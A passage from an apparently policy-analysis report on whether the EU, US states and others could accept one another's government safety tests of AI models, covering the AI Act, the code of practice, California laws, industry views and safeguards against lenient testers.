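Neither Article 92 nor the rest of the regulation requires the Commission to accept another government's test. A developer could submit British or American findings, but the AI Office would decide whether to run its own evaluation. It might not need one if the findings resolved its questions about compliance.

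The Commission can also appoint independent experts to test on its behalf. In judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. If the Commission wanted to appoint a foreign institute, the agreements that gave the institute access to models might count against the institute.

The AI Act mentions mutual recognition for conformity assessment, which checks whether high-risk AI systems meet the act's requirements. Under *Article 39*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, a foreign body may do these assessments for the EU if its country has an agreement with the EU and the body meets equivalent requirements. The European Commission's *Recital 127* says the Commission should pursue such agreements. These provisions do not cover the AI Office's evaluations of general-purpose models.

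The code of practice may allow more use of foreign tests. Companies that sign it must have independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models. They are exempt if a model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies or if they cannot find a qualified evaluator, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopaedia article. The code treats evaluators as independent if they are free from the developer's money and control, regardless of nationality. A British or American test might therefore help a company meet this commitment, although the AI Office could still run its own evaluation.

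#### American states

State laws could add further checks on the same companies. California's SB-1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Such an audit examines whether a company has followed the law and its own safety plan, and a government test of the model would cover only part of this. An auditor could use CAISI's results for that part, but the results would not replace the audit unless the law allowed it.

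California's later law, SB 53 of 2025, instead requires large developers to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators helped assess a model's risks. A company can mention a government test in this disclosure, but doing so does not mean the state accepts the test's conclusions.

### Developers, institutes and the fear of lenient testers

Businesses mainly want consistency. Sarah Cameron, a technology lawyer at Pinsent Masons, welcomed the 2024 memorandum because companies stand to benefit when agencies in different countries test in the same way. CEPA quoted Anthropic's Jack Clark as calling third-party testing "a really important part of the AI ecosystem". Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, told IT Pro that testing for national security risks depends on expertise "uniquely held" by bodies such as CAISI and UK AISI. Microsoft plans to share testing methods through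 the international network.

Support for testing does not always extend to mandatory testing. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, objected to a draft of the code of practice under which companies would give outside evaluators enough time, engineering support, computing budgets and "non-restrictive" access. It argued that the code should recognise other kinds of outside scrutiny after release, such as rewards for people who report flaws. These are cheaper for the developer, but they cannot influence the launch.

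Charnock and colleagues argue that the benefits of wider access may outweigh the drawbacks, since companies often volunteer for tests that no law requires. This is reasonable evidence that access is worthwhile when a company has chosen one or two testers, but weak evidence on whether the same company would welcome ten.

Critics of mutual recognition mainly worry that developers would choose the most lenient tester. If every government accepted every other government's results, a company could take its model to an institute that uses weak attacks or tests few tasks. In the invented example above, a test with a 70% chance of finding the danger left a 3.2% risk after a clean result. A test with only a 30% chance would leave a risk of about 7%, and if the clean result was wrong, every government that accepted it would make the same mistake.

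Common methods and inspections reduce this danger because the results then depend less on who runs the test. Governments could also choose the tester themselves, as the Commission does when it appoints an expert, though developers may object to its choice.

Partners could also guard against lenient testing by repeating some tests at random. If they repeated one in five, and a repeat always exposed lenient testing, an institute that tested ten models leniently would have an 11% chance of escaping notice (0.8¹⁰). This would burden developers far less than repeating every test, and it would also catch honest mistakes.

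Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues worry instead that a few institutes control the tests while others merely contribute to them. They want every participant in a joint exercise to have direct access to the model and to lead at least one part of the work. This would help smaller institutes prove their competence, which they need to do before anyone can recognise their results. But for an unreleased model, it would bring back much of the burden that mutual recognition is supposed to remove. Smaller institutes could instead build up their record on public models, where an extra tester creates almost no work for the developer.
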